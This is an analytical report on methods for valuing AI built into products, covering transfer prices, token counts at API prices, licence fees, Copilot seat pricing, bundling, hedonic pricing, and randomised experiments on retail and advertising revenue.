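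A profit split would make DeepMind's turnover much more informative, because its fee would rise and fall with the profits of the products that use its research. But the draft doesn't require a profit split, and cost plus may still be correct if DeepMind does contract research while other companies own the results and control the risk. KPMG (2026) judges that the draft leaves the conceptual framework largely unchanged. PwC adds that the DEMPE rules are unchanged and that the draft does not explain how to split losses, which matters when a model has cost more to develop than it has earned so far.

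The draft is also not yet official guidance. The OECD took written comments until 22 July and planned a public consultation for November, and EY notes that the text does not yet represent a consensus among OECD members. The law firm Macfarlanes sees a possible conflict with the more prescriptive approach that HMRC, the UK tax authority, takes to high-value services. DeepMind Technologies disclosed reviews covering open tax years, which may or may not concern transfer prices, but gave no details, saying that further disclosure could seriously harm its position.

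The draft also leaves open how to treat share awards, according to PwC, and this question affects AI companies more than most. EY adds that the OECD is asking for views on the awards' timing, accounting and valuation. Staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary cost £258 million in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards, for an average of 110 people, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). If half of this was share awards and the parent paid for the research at cost plus 10%, the subsidiary's profit would be £25.8 million with the awards included in the cost base and £12.9 million without them. A rising share price could also increase the apparent cost of the research without any change in the work.

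The draft's advice on records could eventually matter more to analysts than its advice on methods. EY lists the evidence that companies could keep, including a written explanation of the benefit they expected from a service and, if the benefit did not appear, why. Companies that followed this advice might have internal estimates of what AI research was worth to each product. Tax authorities would see these estimates, but investors generally would not.

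### What happens when courts value the technology

Two American cases show how hard it is to measure more than cost. Both concern technology inside a consumer service rather than technology its owner mainly sold, so they are reasonable guides to embedded AI.

In 2010 Facebook gave an Irish subsidiary the right to use its platform outside the United States and Canada. The subsidiary agreed to share the cost of future development and to pay for what already existed, including the software and the user base. Facebook valued those existing assets at $6.3 billion. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) first valued them at $13.9 billion, then argued for $19.9 billion at trial. In *Facebook v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court accepted the IRS's discounted income method but changed several of its inputs and arrived at about $7.8 billion, 24% above Facebook's figure and 61% below the IRS's figure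 at trial.

The gap was wider in *Amazon v. Commissioner* (2017). Amazon had transferred the rights to its European business's technology, brand and customer information to a subsidiary in Luxembourg, which paid about $255 million for them. The IRS forecast the European business's future income, discounted it and concluded that the subsidiary should have paid about $3.5 billion, almost fourteen times as much. The court rejected that calculation because the IRS had valued technology with a limited life as if it would last forever, and had included things, such as Amazon's workforce, that the law at the time did not treat as transferable intangible property. It instead adjusted the comparable prices that Amazon had proposed, including what independent retailers paid to use its website technology, and left the parties to compute the total. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2019.

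Arithmetic helps explain why these disagreements are so large. Suppose an AI model adds $100 million a year to a company's profit. The table shows what the model is worth today if the buyer requires a yearly return of 18% or 12%.

| How long the extra profit lasts | At 18% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | $157 million | $169 million |
| Five years | $313 million | $360 million |
| For ever, at the same level | $556 million | $833 million |
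| For ever, growing 5% a year | $769 million | $1,429 million |

The largest value is nine times the smallest, although the first year's profit is the same in every case. The required return hardly affects the value of a model that lasts two years, but it greatly affects the value of one whose benefits last forever. Nobody can observe either how long a model will last or the correct return.

The useful life of an AI model depends on what counts as part of the asset. Developers replace their models quickly, but the data, software and experience from an old model help engineers build the next one. If those count as part of the asset, its life is much longer and the IRS's approach in the Amazon case looks more reasonable. If they belong to the staff or to the business as a whole, a short life, perhaps two years, is better. Since the transfer in the Amazon case, US regulations have specifically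 provided for the discounted income method in arrangements like Facebook's, and a 2017 law has added the workforce to the definition of intangible property. These changes help the IRS to count more of the value, but they don't make the forecasts any more certain.

### A floor at cost

Alphabet kept paying DeepMind's transfer price, so its managers presumably expected the research to be worth at least that much to the group. DeepMind's 2024 turnover therefore gives a rough minimum of £1.3 billion for the benefit they expected from the work covered that year, or £1.1 billion without the mark-up, which is a payment from one Alphabet company to another. The benefit could arrive years later, and could come from models sold directly as well as from embedded AI.

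This floor applies only to the value the group expected. A group can spend heavily on research that fails, and a subsidiary paid its costs plus a markup will still report a profit. The floor also leaves out the product teams' own costs and possibly the cost of computing, which another Alphabet company may pay. The accounts put no ceiling on the value either, since a model that added £2 billion to Google's profits could generate the same fees as one that added £20 billion.

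Profit splits and discounted income would produce prices that reflect value more closely, but the accuracy of those prices would depend on first estimating the value. To split the profit from AI in Search, an accountant would need to know how much profit the AI had added, and nobody observes the profit Search would have made without it.

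## What would the same AI cost if it were bought separately?

DeepMind's fee follows the laboratory's costs, so it gives only a minimum value. Market prices are another starting point, because Google and Microsoft also sell AI that closely resembles the AI inside their own products. An analyst can value the built-in AI at the price that outside customers pay. This is called imputation, which means using a stated rule to assign a money value to something that has no observed price. The price can be the rate per token for using a model, the fee one company pays to put another's model in its product, or the extra that customers pay for software with AI in it.

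### Tokens multiplied by the API price

Google's own products use models that Google also rents to outside developers through its API. The imputation estimates the bill that those products would face as outside customers:

imputed value = (all tokens processed − tokens processed for API customers) × average price per token

Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Google was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is a million billion), and that customers were using 7 billion tokens a minute directly through its API. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so API use came to about 0.3 quadrillion tokens a month. That leaves roughly 1 quadrillion a month, or 12 quadrillion a year, for Google's own products. Those tokens would cost $6 billion a year at $0.50 per million, or $60 billion at $5 per million.

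Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, including about 19 billion a minute through its API, according to Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*. Subtracting API use leaves about 2.4 quadrillion a month, or 28.5 quadrillion a year, which would cost $14 billion at the lower price and $143 billion at the higher one. About 4% of this was not used in products, because Google's developers were using over 3 trillion tokens a day in their own AI tools.

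*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that API use had since grown to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 1.4 quadrillion a month, more than Google's entire monthly total a year before. If API use is still about a quarter of the total, as it was in October 2025 and May 2026, Google's own products now use around 4 quadrillion tokens a month. Because this is an extrapolation, the calculations below use the May figures.

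The price is harder to determine than the volume. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists different rates for input, output and cached input (text that the model has recently processed and can reuse). The table is based on an assumed mix of 60% new input, 30% cached input and 10% output tokens. Google does not publish its actual mix.

| Gemini model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Average for this mix | Google's own use for a year |
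|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $0.025 | $1.50 | $0.31 | $9 billion |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.03 | $2.50 | $0.44 | $13 billion |
| 3.8 Flash, to 31 December 2026 | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | $0.85 | $24 billion |
| 3.8 Flash, from 1 January 2027 | $1.50 | $0.15 | $7.50 | $1.70 | $48 billion |
| 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $3.35 | $96 billion |
| 4 Carbon, from 1 December 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $4.46 | $127 billion |

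The largest figure is about fourteen times the smallest for the same tokens. An estimate based on the price of 3.8 Flash would also double on New Year's Day, when a promotional discount ends.

Google's sales pitch gives some support to a price near $5 per million tokens for the most capable models. Pichai claimed that a company processing 1 trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of them from other leading models to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The company would be moving 292 trillion tokens a year, so the saving is about $3.40 per million. At the mix above, 3.5 Flash costs about $1.85 per million, which puts the other models at about $5.25.

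An average price of $5 per million tokens is almost certainly too high. In May 2026, Google's API customers were using tokens at a rate of about 10 quadrillion a year. At $5 per million, they would have paid Google $50 billion a year. That is half of Google Cloud's annualised second-quarter revenue, which also includes Workspace and rented computing capacity. If outside customers pay much less than $5 on average, Google's own use should not be valued at $5 either.

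### What the token method gets wrong

Tokens vary in how useful they are. A chatbot normally reprocesses the whole conversation each time the user writes something. If each of ten turns adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new. Images, speech and video also count as tokens, at very different rates. At Google Cloud's conversion rates, a minute of speech is 1,500 tokens and a minute of a talking video avatar is about 370,000. Many models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Google bills that reasoning as output. Pichai's totals don't separate any of these, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from people using AI more.

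Like an internal price set at marginal cost, an API price makes AI look less valuable when the AI becomes cheaper to run. Microsoft said in July 2026 that its own image model had cut chip costs for some work in PowerPoint by up to 84%. A value imputed from the cheaper model's price would fall sharply, even if PowerPoint's users got equally good pictures.

List prices usually overstate what large customers pay. Google offers volume discounts and a 50% discount for batch jobs, which don't need immediate results. Over 375 Google Cloud customers each processed more than 1 trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, and buyers of that size are the best comparison for Google Search. However, Search has to return answers immediately, and Google Cloud charges 80% above the standard rate for priority service on models such as 3.1 Pro. The right rate for AI Overviews could therefore be above or below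 the list price.

List prices also include a profit margin, so they overstate what the AI costs Google to run. When computing capacity is scarce, as Microsoft says it is on its own cloud, Hirshleifer's argument for using the market price still applies, but only to small amounts of capacity. Google's products use roughly three times as many tokens as its API customers, and if Google put all of those products' capacity on the market at once, the price would fall.

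The most serious bias comes from use that would disappear if people had to pay for it. Google often shows AI Overviews to people who did not ask for them. Suppose an answer costs 0.3 cents at API prices, so ten answers have an imputed value of 3 cents. That value is too high if one answer is worth 2 cents to its reader and the other nine are worth nothing, but too low if that one answer is worth 10 cents.

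Charging for use does not always reduce it. Microsoft moved GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, to usage-based billing in June 2026, and by October the credits that customers spent on its agent features had more than doubled, according to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*. But programmers' employers can see what the tool produces, and they pay for it from a budget. Price still matters to employers. Pichai said in May that many companies were "already blowing through their annual token budgets". *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Amy Hood expects office workers to take up metered pricing more slowly than programmers. People who use a free search engine would probably be far more reluctant to accept it.

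The token count also leaves out the cost of web search. An outside developer who wanted to build something like AI Overviews would need search as well as a model, and Google Cloud charges $14 per 1,000 searches after a free allowance, or 1.4 cents each. A 500-token answer from 3.5 Flash-Lite costs about 0.13 cents, so the model would be less than a tenth of the developer's bill. Google's replacement cost is different because it would run its search index with or without AI, so most of the 1.4 cents doesn't belong in the value of the AI. The count probably also omits older kinds of machine learning, such as many of the models that rank advertisements, even though these may earn Google more than its chatbots do.

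### What Apple pays for Gemini

A licence fee is a price that two companies have negotiated for AI inside a particular product, so using it avoids counting tokens. Valuers call the general approach "relief from royalty" because a company that owns a technology saves the fee it would otherwise pay to license it.

The best-known example is Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models, including those behind a more personalised Siri, on Google's Gemini models. The announcement did not include a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year. That figure came from unnamed sources, not from either company.

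An analyst could carry this fee over to another product by the number of users:

imputed value = licence fee ÷ licensee's users × own users

Apple reported about 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, so an annual fee of $1 billion is 40 cents a device. AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May, so its imputed value at that rate is about $1 billion a year. But many of Apple's devices are too old to run the new Siri. If only 500 million could, the fee would be $2 a device and the imputed value of AI Overviews would be about $5 billion a year. Both results are far below most of the token estimates, although those cover all of Google's products, not just AI Overviews.

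Apple's fee to Google probably doesn't cover the same things as an API price. An API price covers both the model and the chips that run it, but Bloomberg reported that the model would run on Apple's own servers, in which case Apple would pay separately for most of the computing. This arrangement would also keep users' requests away from Google. If Google could learn from those requests, it would probably accept a lower fee, and Apple would probably demand one.

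Google also pays Apple under a much larger contract. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case over search showed that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. Companies with two contracts can easily shift value between them, for instance by agreeing to a low fee for Gemini and a slightly smaller payment for search. Google may also benefit from being inside Siri, apart from any fee, because it keeps OpenAI or Anthropic out of that position.

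Bargaining power affects the fee even if there is no other contract. Suppose that putting Gemini in Siri would be worth $10 billion a year to Apple, and that the best rival model, after its own fee, would leave Apple $9 billion better off. Apple would then pay Google at most $1 billion. The fee would measure only Gemini's advantage over the next-best model and leave out the other $9 billion. If a rival caught up with Gemini, the fee could fall almost to Google's cost of supplying the model while Siri remained just as useful. As with search users, losing one company's AI is different from losing all AI, and Apple's fee is evidence only about the first.

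### Seats multiplied by the price of an add-on

Microsoft sells Microsoft 365 Copilot to businesses as an add-on to its office software, at a list price of $30 per user per month, or $360 a year. UC Today's *Microsoft Earnings* (2026) reported that Copilot had passed 20 million paid seats (licences for one user each) in April 2026, up from 15 million in January. Microsoft put the number at over 30 million in July. Millward noted that the company gave no new figure in October.

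| Date | Paid Copilot seats | Seats × $360 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | $5.4 billion a year |
| April 2026 | over 20 million | $7.2 billion a year |
| July 2026 | over 30 million | $10.8 billion a year |

These figures are rough upper bounds on what Microsoft earns from the seats, because large customers can expect discounts and Microsoft sells a cheaper version to small and medium-sized businesses. Accenture, a consultancy, had more than 740,000 seats in April, which would cost $266 million a year at list price. The July figure is slightly more than the roughly $10 billion that Microsoft seems to have earned from all its AI customers except OpenAI in the year to June. Most of that gap exists because Microsoft had far fewer seats for most of the year, but the comparison still suggests that revenue per seat is well below $360.

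The bound covers only seats. Microsoft now also charges for some uses of Copilot by the amount of work done, including Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks. On 1 December 2026, it turned this billing on by default for small businesses' Copilot licences, with an adjustable spending limit. As metered sales grow, seats multiplied by price could underestimate Copilot's revenue.

The add-on's price also doesn't show what Copilot is worth to people who have not bought it. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 seats. At $360 each, Copilot for all of them would cost $169 billion a year, but only about 6% of those seats had Copilot in July. For the other 94%, employers either judged that Copilot was worth less than $30 a month or had not yet decided.

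The price is a minimum estimate of the AI's value to customers who bought it and roughly a maximum for those who considered it and refused. If an employer would have paid $100 per worker but pays $30, the $70 gain to the employer is not counted in revenue. Employers may also overestimate or underestimate the value, since they often buy software before they know how much time it will save.

### What a price rise measures

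When a company adds AI to an existing plan, there is no add-on price to multiply. Analysts can use the increase in the plan's price instead:

imputed value = (price with AI − price without AI) × subscribers

In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its consumer Microsoft 365 plans in the United States and raised the price of the Personal plan from $6.99 to $9.99 a month and the Family plan from $9.99 to $12.99. Every 10 million subscribers who accept the $3 increase pay an extra $360 million a year.

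The "price without AI" should be what the plan would have cost at the same time without Copilot, and last year's price is a poor substitute for that. Microsoft had charged $9.99 for the Family plan since launching its predecessor in 2013, while American consumer prices rose by about 38%. If its price had kept up with inflation, the plan would have cost about $13.80 by January 2025 without any AI. Microsoft also justified the increase partly by the many features it had added over those years. But without AI, competition from free office software might have forced Microsoft to cut its price, and then the $3 increase would be too low an estimate of the AI's price.

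A price rise lifts a company's reported revenue growth only temporarily. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft's consumer Microsoft 365 revenue grew 22% at constant exchange rates while subscriptions grew 7%, so revenue per subscription rose about 14%. Revenue growth slowed to 16% in the following quarter, although subscribers who had accepted the higher price were still paying it. Hood attributed the slowdown to the price increase starting to drop out of the comparison with the previous year.

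Microsoft offered something closer to the right comparison when it let existing subscribers move to a "Classic" plan, which had the same office software without Copilot at the old price. People who knew about both plans and kept the more expensive one presumably thought Copilot was worth at least the difference, or that switching was not worth the trouble.

Whether subscribers knew about the Classic plan is the subject of a court case in Australia. Microsoft had raised the annual price of the Personal plan there from A$109 to A$159, and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC, Microsoft told subscribers to accept the higher price or cancel, and mentioned the Classic plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised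 the following month and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to Classic.

The extra payment from 2.7 million subscribers totals between A$108 million and A$135 million a year, depending on how many had each plan. If the ACCC is right, many of those subscribers were choosing between the new price and losing Word and Excel, so the total is not evidence of what they thought Copilot was worth. The share who switched after Microsoft's apology would be much better evidence.

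### Why a bundle's price can mislead

Even if customers are perfectly informed, a bundle's price can rise by much more or less than the average value of what the company added. In 1963, the economist George Stigler explained why film distributors sold films to cinemas in bundles. Bundling helps a seller when customers disagree about which part is valuable, because they then differ less in how much they value the whole than in how much they value each part.

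Suppose an office suite has two customers. Ana would pay up to $12 a month for it and Ben up to $20. The company can't charge them different prices, and its costs are the same whatever it sells. It earns the most by charging $12 and selling to both, which brings in $24 a month. The company then adds an AI assistant that one of them values at $9 a month and the other at $3, an average of $6.

| | Ana's value for the bundle | Ben's value for the bundle | Best price for the bundle | Price rise |
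|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana values the AI at $9, Ben at $3 | $21 | $23 | $21 | $9 |
| Ana values the AI at $3, Ben at $9 | $15 | $29 | $15 | $3 |

The AI has the same average value in both rows, but the price rise overstates that value by half in the first row and understates it by half in the second. The rise depends on Ana in both cases, because the company would lose her as a customer if it charged any more.

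In the second row, the company would earn $33 by selling the suite to both customers for $12 each and the AI to Ben for $9, compared with $30 from the bundle. A company that bundles despite earning less must have another reason, such as getting people used to its AI before a rival does. Google's decision to replace a $20 Workspace add-on with a $2 increase for everyone might be an example. It would also make sense if few customers had been buying the add-on. Alphabet reported in October 2025 that Workspace revenue was growing at a double-digit rate because of higher revenue per seat and more seats. If the AI attracted some of those new customers or kept old ones from leaving, the $2 increase leaves out that part of its value.

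The price rise from adding a good is a better guide to its value when the bundle is very large. Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson showed in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999) that, as a seller adds many goods to a bundle, customers' valuations of the whole bundle tend to converge on the average. The seller can then charge close to that average, and the price rise for one more good approaches its average value. The result depends on customers' tastes for different goods being largely unrelated and on copies costing almost nothing. AI fits the second condition badly, since every answer uses computing capacity.

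Dividing a bundle's price among its parts is also arbitrary. In May 2026 Microsoft launched E7, a business plan with a list price of $99 a month per seat. It combines four products that cost about $117 separately: the E5 office and security package ($60), Copilot ($30), Agent 365, which manages AI agents ($15), and the Entra identity tools ($12). Copilot's share could be its separate price of $30, about $25 if every part gets the same percentage discount, or $12, which is what a customer already buying the other parts would pay to add it. E7 had millions of paid seats by October 2026, and for each million, using $30 instead of $12 adds $216 million a year to Copilot's imputed revenue.

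### Adjusting prices for quality

Statisticians who measure inflation have a related problem. If a product's price rises because the product has improved, they shouldn't count all of the rise as inflation. One of their tools is hedonic pricing, which treats a product as a collection of characteristics and estimates a price for each one by comparing many products. For office software, a simple version would be:

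monthly price = base + a × terabytes of storage + b × (1 if the plan includes AI, 0 if not)

Suppose a plan with 1 terabyte of storage and no AI costs $10, one with 2 terabytes and no AI costs $12, and one with 2 terabytes and AI costs $17. The second terabyte then adds $2 to the price, and AI adds $5. If the provider of the first plan doubles its storage, adds AI and charges $14, the price rises by 40%. But a plan with those features would normally cost $17, so the quality-adjusted price falls by about 18%. With real data, an analyst would run a regression on many plans, because other differences between plans also affect their prices.

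The estimate of b could serve as a measure of the value of embedded AI, with the advantage that it holds the other features constant. For Workspace, though, the answer depends heavily on where b comes from. When Google stopped selling the AI add-on separately, customers who had been buying it paid 56% less for the same package, while those with no use for AI paid 17% more. Setting b at $20 treats every customer as having received the 56% price cut, while setting it at zero treats them all as having faced the 17% increase.

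Sherwin Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974), the standard theoretical account, shows that in a competitive market with a wide range of products, the price of a characteristic matches what a little more of it is worth to the buyers who choose that product. That price does not measure the characteristic's total value to all buyers. Office software fits the theory less well, because two companies dominate the market and can set the price of AI to win customers or discourage them from leaving. Software companies also tend to put AI in their most expensive plans alongside security and management tools, which makes it hard to use a regression to separate what customers pay for AI from what they pay for the other features.

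The method also needs some products without AI, and these are disappearing. Google stopped selling its Workspace AI add-on in January 2025, so the $20 price is for an assistant that ran on much weaker models than the current assistant does.

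## How do experiments isolate the sales and advertising revenue that AI adds?

Methods based on prices need a product without AI for comparison, and such products are becoming rare. A company can create the comparison by withholding the AI from a randomly chosen group of customers, known as a holdout. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike in every other way, so the holdout's spending is an estimate of what the other customers would have spent without the AI. Comparing people who choose to use an AI tool with people who don't is less reliable because the two groups may differ in other ways, which is the problem with Amazon's figure for shoppers who use Rufus.

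### From random groups to an annual sum

One of the field experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* took place at an online retailer that sells to more than 100 countries. The retailer's search engine translates each query into English before looking for products. The retailer wanted to know whether generative AI that works out what a shopper means would find better matches than a basic translation.

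In May and June 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,849,382 shoppers searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish to two groups. They gave 920,194 the AI and left the other 929,188 with basic translation. Each shopper stayed in the same group for the nine days of the test. To catch errors in the assignment, the researchers checked before the test that the groups had similar ages, past orders and past spending.

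The outcome was each shopper's spending, including zeros for those who bought nothing. About 91% bought nothing, and average spending was $2.24. Shoppers with the AI spent $0.0648 more on average than those without it, an effect size equal to 2.9% of the control group's average.

Two random groups would spend slightly different amounts even if the AI did nothing, because a few shoppers spend far more than the rest. The standard error measures how large a difference chance typically produces. It depends on how much spending varies between shoppers (here, a standard deviation of $21.41) and on the size of the groups:

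standard error = $21.41 × √(1/920,194 + 1/929,188) ≈ $0.031

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the effect, which gives $0.065 ± $0.062. The estimated gain is therefore between 0.3 and 12.6 cents per shopper, or between 0.1% and 5.7% of sales. If the retailer repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. Even with almost two million shoppers, the interval is too wide to distinguish a trivial gain from a very large one, and halving its width would take four times as many shoppers.

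If the nine-day effect stays constant, multiplying it by 40.6 to cover a full year gives $2.63 per shopper. For a retailer with 100 million such shoppers, that is $263 million a year, with a confidence interval from $13 million to $513 million. These figures are sales, and the retailer's profit would be much smaller.

### Seven experiments at one retailer

The researchers obtained detailed data on five uses of generative AI, which the retailer tested between September 2023 and June 2024. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

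| Use of AI | What the control group had | Sample and duration | Effect on sales | 95% interval | Effect on share making a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before buying | A message that no service was available | 44,614 shoppers, two months | +16.3% | 5% to 28% | +21.7% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation | 1,849,382 shoppers, nine days | +2.9% | 0.1% to 5.7% | +1.2% |
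| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, or none | 4,772,937 shoppers, one week | +2.1% | 0.4% to 3.8% | +1.3% |
| Marketing messages sent to phones | Standard messages written by staff | 13,715,528 shoppers, one day | +1.6% | −5% to 8% | +3.0% |
| Titles of advertisements on Google | Titles written by sellers | 1,244,016 products, twelve days | −4.5% | −12% to 3% | −2.3% |

The last two effects on sales are null results, because their intervals include zero. Only about 40% of the shoppers in the marketing group received AI-written messages, which diluted any effect. If the retailer chose that 40% at random, the effect on those who received them was about 4%, though this estimate is just as uncertain. The AI's advertising titles attracted fewer views and clicks than the sellers' titles. The model had no special training in advertising, and it tended to remove popular phrases such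 as "New Arrival".

For the other two uses, the researchers had only the retailer's own analysis, with no measure of statistical significance. AI agents that helped sellers contest chargebacks (refunds that customers demand through their banks) raised the success rate by 15%, and live translation of customer service chats raised reported satisfaction by 5.2%.

The chatbot's large effect depends on comparing it with no help at all. In a separate comparison with human agents, shoppers who used the chatbot spent 3.7% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Those who could also be passed on to a human spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, but the evidence for this was weaker than for the 16.3%. For a retailer that would otherwise have hired agents, the chatbot's value is therefore the wages saved and perhaps a modest increase in sales. The effect of AI product descriptions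 also depended on what they replaced. In the English-language test, AI text raised sales by 6.5% for products whose original descriptions had fewer than 50 words and had no significant effect on the others.

Almost all the gains came from more people buying something. None of the five experiments found a significant change in how much buyers spent. Product returns and customer ratings did not get worse, which suggests that the AI was not leading people to make purchases they later regretted. Returns fell by 3.9% for the product descriptions and by 11.4% for the marketing messages.

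Shoppers who had bought less from the retailer gained the most, probably because they found it harder to search and had less information for judging products. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more than established ones, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this. The researchers found no consistent pattern across product types.

### How the sum of $5 per consumer is built

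The researchers converted the four positive effects into annual amounts per consumer and added them up. Search contributes $2.63, the chatbot $1.31 to $1.64, product descriptions $0.54, and marketing messages $0.15 to $0.37, for a total of $4.63 to $5.18. The lower figure for the chatbot compares humans assisted by AI with humans alone, and the lower figure for marketing messages does not adjust for shoppers who never received one.

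This range reflects only the choice of comparison, not random variation. The experiments had almost no shoppers in common, so their standard errors can be combined. The resulting 95% interval is about $2.00 to $8.30 for the higher total and $1.70 to $7.60 for the lower one.

The annual amounts also depend on how often people use each feature. Multiplying the chatbot's two-month effect by six assumes that a typical consumer asks a question before buying about once every two months. If consumers asked only once a year, the chatbot would add $0.27 instead of $1.64, and the higher total would drop to $3.81. The search estimate comes from three languages that the old translation system handled badly, so the gain for people who search in English could be much smaller.

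Adding the four effects assumes that they don't overlap. If a marketing message and better search results could each lead a shopper to buy the same lamp, both features might get credit for that sale in separate tests. The features could also reinforce each other, for example if better search results brought more people to the improved descriptions. The experiments can't show whether overlap or reinforcement has the larger effect, because the retailer tested each feature separately.

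The sum also holds only if effects measured over days or weeks last all year. Shoppers might come to trust the AI more or grow tired of it, and some may have bought sooner what they would otherwise have bought later. The researchers looked for lost sales elsewhere in the shop and found no significant effect, but they had no data to test for earlier buying. The study did not cover sales lost by other retailers.

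The $5 measures sales rather than profit, because the study has no data on what the AI cost to build and run. Some of those sales belong to independent sellers who use the retailer's platform, so not all of the $5 is the retailer's revenue. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the retailer during the project, and a third was its employee. It is reassuring that they published the failed advertising titles, although they left that experiment out of the $5.

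### What Meta and Google say their advertising AI adds

Advertising platforms run similar experiments on a much larger scale but publish far less about them. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that a group of improvements raised clicks on Facebook advertisements by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. If both figures come from the same test, each click became about 7% more likely to lead to a conversion. Li gave no sample size, duration or confidence interval. A separate pilot, in which language models helped infer users' preferences, raised conversions inside advertisers' apps by 1% on Instagram.

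Meta repeated the Facebook figures in October, and *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the systems behind them. Andromeda makes the first selection from the available advertisements. The Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) uses a person's history with advertisements to judge which are relevant, and GenRecs predicts which will suit that person, including new ones that few people have seen. Meta (2025) says it trained GEM on thousands of chips, at the scale of a large language model.

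Google said in July 2026 that advertisers who used AI Max or Performance Max got 15% more conversions on average, or conversions worth 15% more in total, "at a similar return on ad spend", according to Search Engine Land's *Google says AI Max unlocks billions of new monetizable searches* (2026). AI Max uses Google's Gemini models to match ads to searches beyond the keywords an advertiser has chosen. Performance Max runs one automated campaign across Search, YouTube and Google's other services. More than 500,000 advertisers had adopted AI Max by July 2026.

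### Who keeps the gain

Return on ad spend is an advertiser's sales divided by what it pays for advertising. If sales rise by 15% and the return stays the same, advertising costs must also have risen by 15%. Suppose a shop spends $100,000 on Google advertisements that bring in $500,000 of sales, and earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales before paying for advertising.

| | Before | With the AI tool |
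|---|---|---|
| Sales from advertisements | $500,000 | $575,000 |
| Profit before advertising costs | $150,000 | $172,500 |
| Paid to Google | $100,000 | $115,000 |
| Profit after advertising costs | $50,000 | $57,500 |

The shop's sales rise by $75,000, but its profit after advertising rises by only $7,500, while Google receives an extra $15,000. If the shop earned 20 cents before advertising on each dollar of sales, the extra profit would only just cover the extra advertising, and Google would get all of the gain. The table also assumes that none of the new customers would have bought from the shop anyway.

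Google's revenue may rise by less than the full $15,000. If the shop wins an ad slot that another advertiser would have bought for $12,000, Google gains only $3,000. Search Engine Land reports that AI Max has opened up "billions" of searches that previously showed no ads, and most of what advertisers pay for those slots is new revenue for Google.

Some of the shop's new customers may also come from its competitors. Suppose people in a town buy 200 pairs of shoes a month, 100 from each of two shops. One shop adopts an AI tool and sells 115, so the other sells 85. An experiment on the first shop would correctly find a lift of 15%, although total sales haven't changed. If the second shop then adopted the tool too, both might return to 100 pairs while paying more for advertising. Each shop would still lose customers if it gave up the tool, so the tool would have defensive value.

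Meta's accounts give a rough sense of how conversions could turn into revenue. Its advertising revenue rose 27% to $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when it showed 14% more advertisements at an average price 12% higher than a year earlier. Li attributed the higher price to better-performing advertisements, a stronger economy and exchange rates. Better performance would account for about $6.4 billion of the quarter's revenue if it explained the whole 12%, and about $2.3 billion if it explained a third. The true figure could be higher than $6.4 billion, because growth in places where advertisements are cheap was pulling the average price down. AI also helps Meta show more advertisements, since better recommendations keep people on Instagram for longer.

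The following quarter, Meta showed 10% more advertisements at a 14% higher price, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Meta (2026) reported that its total costs grew 68% while revenue grew 26%, and that operating profit fell 37%. These figures show that a lift in conversions reveals little about a platform's profit, but they don't show that the ranking models are unprofitable, because the costs cover far more than advertising AI.

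The run rate for Meta's Advantage+ tools rose from $60 billion in October 2025 to more than $75 billion by July 2026. Both figures include everything advertisers spend through the tools, so the increase may come largely from advertisers moving existing campaigns into Advantage+.

### Tests by advertisers and outside researchers

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, is the best-known check on a platform's claims, though it predates these tools. In its experiments, eBay first stopped advertising on searches for its own name, and almost all the lost clicks came back through unpaid search results. eBay then stopped advertising on other searches in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and sales there barely changed. It had been losing about 63 cents on every dollar it spent, although standard non-experimental estimates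 had suggested a large profit.

As in the retail experiments, newer and less frequent customers responded most. Regular customers accounted for most of eBay's advertising bill, but they would have bought anyway. A tool that gets better at finding people who are about to buy could make this problem worse, because it would report more conversions at a lower cost while adding few extra sales.

In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), Brett Gordon and colleagues compared experimental and non-experimental methods on 15 Facebook campaigns. Two of the researchers worked for Facebook, which supplied the data. In about half of the campaigns, the non-experimental estimates of the increase in purchases that the ads caused were off by a factor of about three. That error is a good reason to ask whether Google's 15% comes from a randomised test with a holdout or from comparing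 advertisers before and after they switched.

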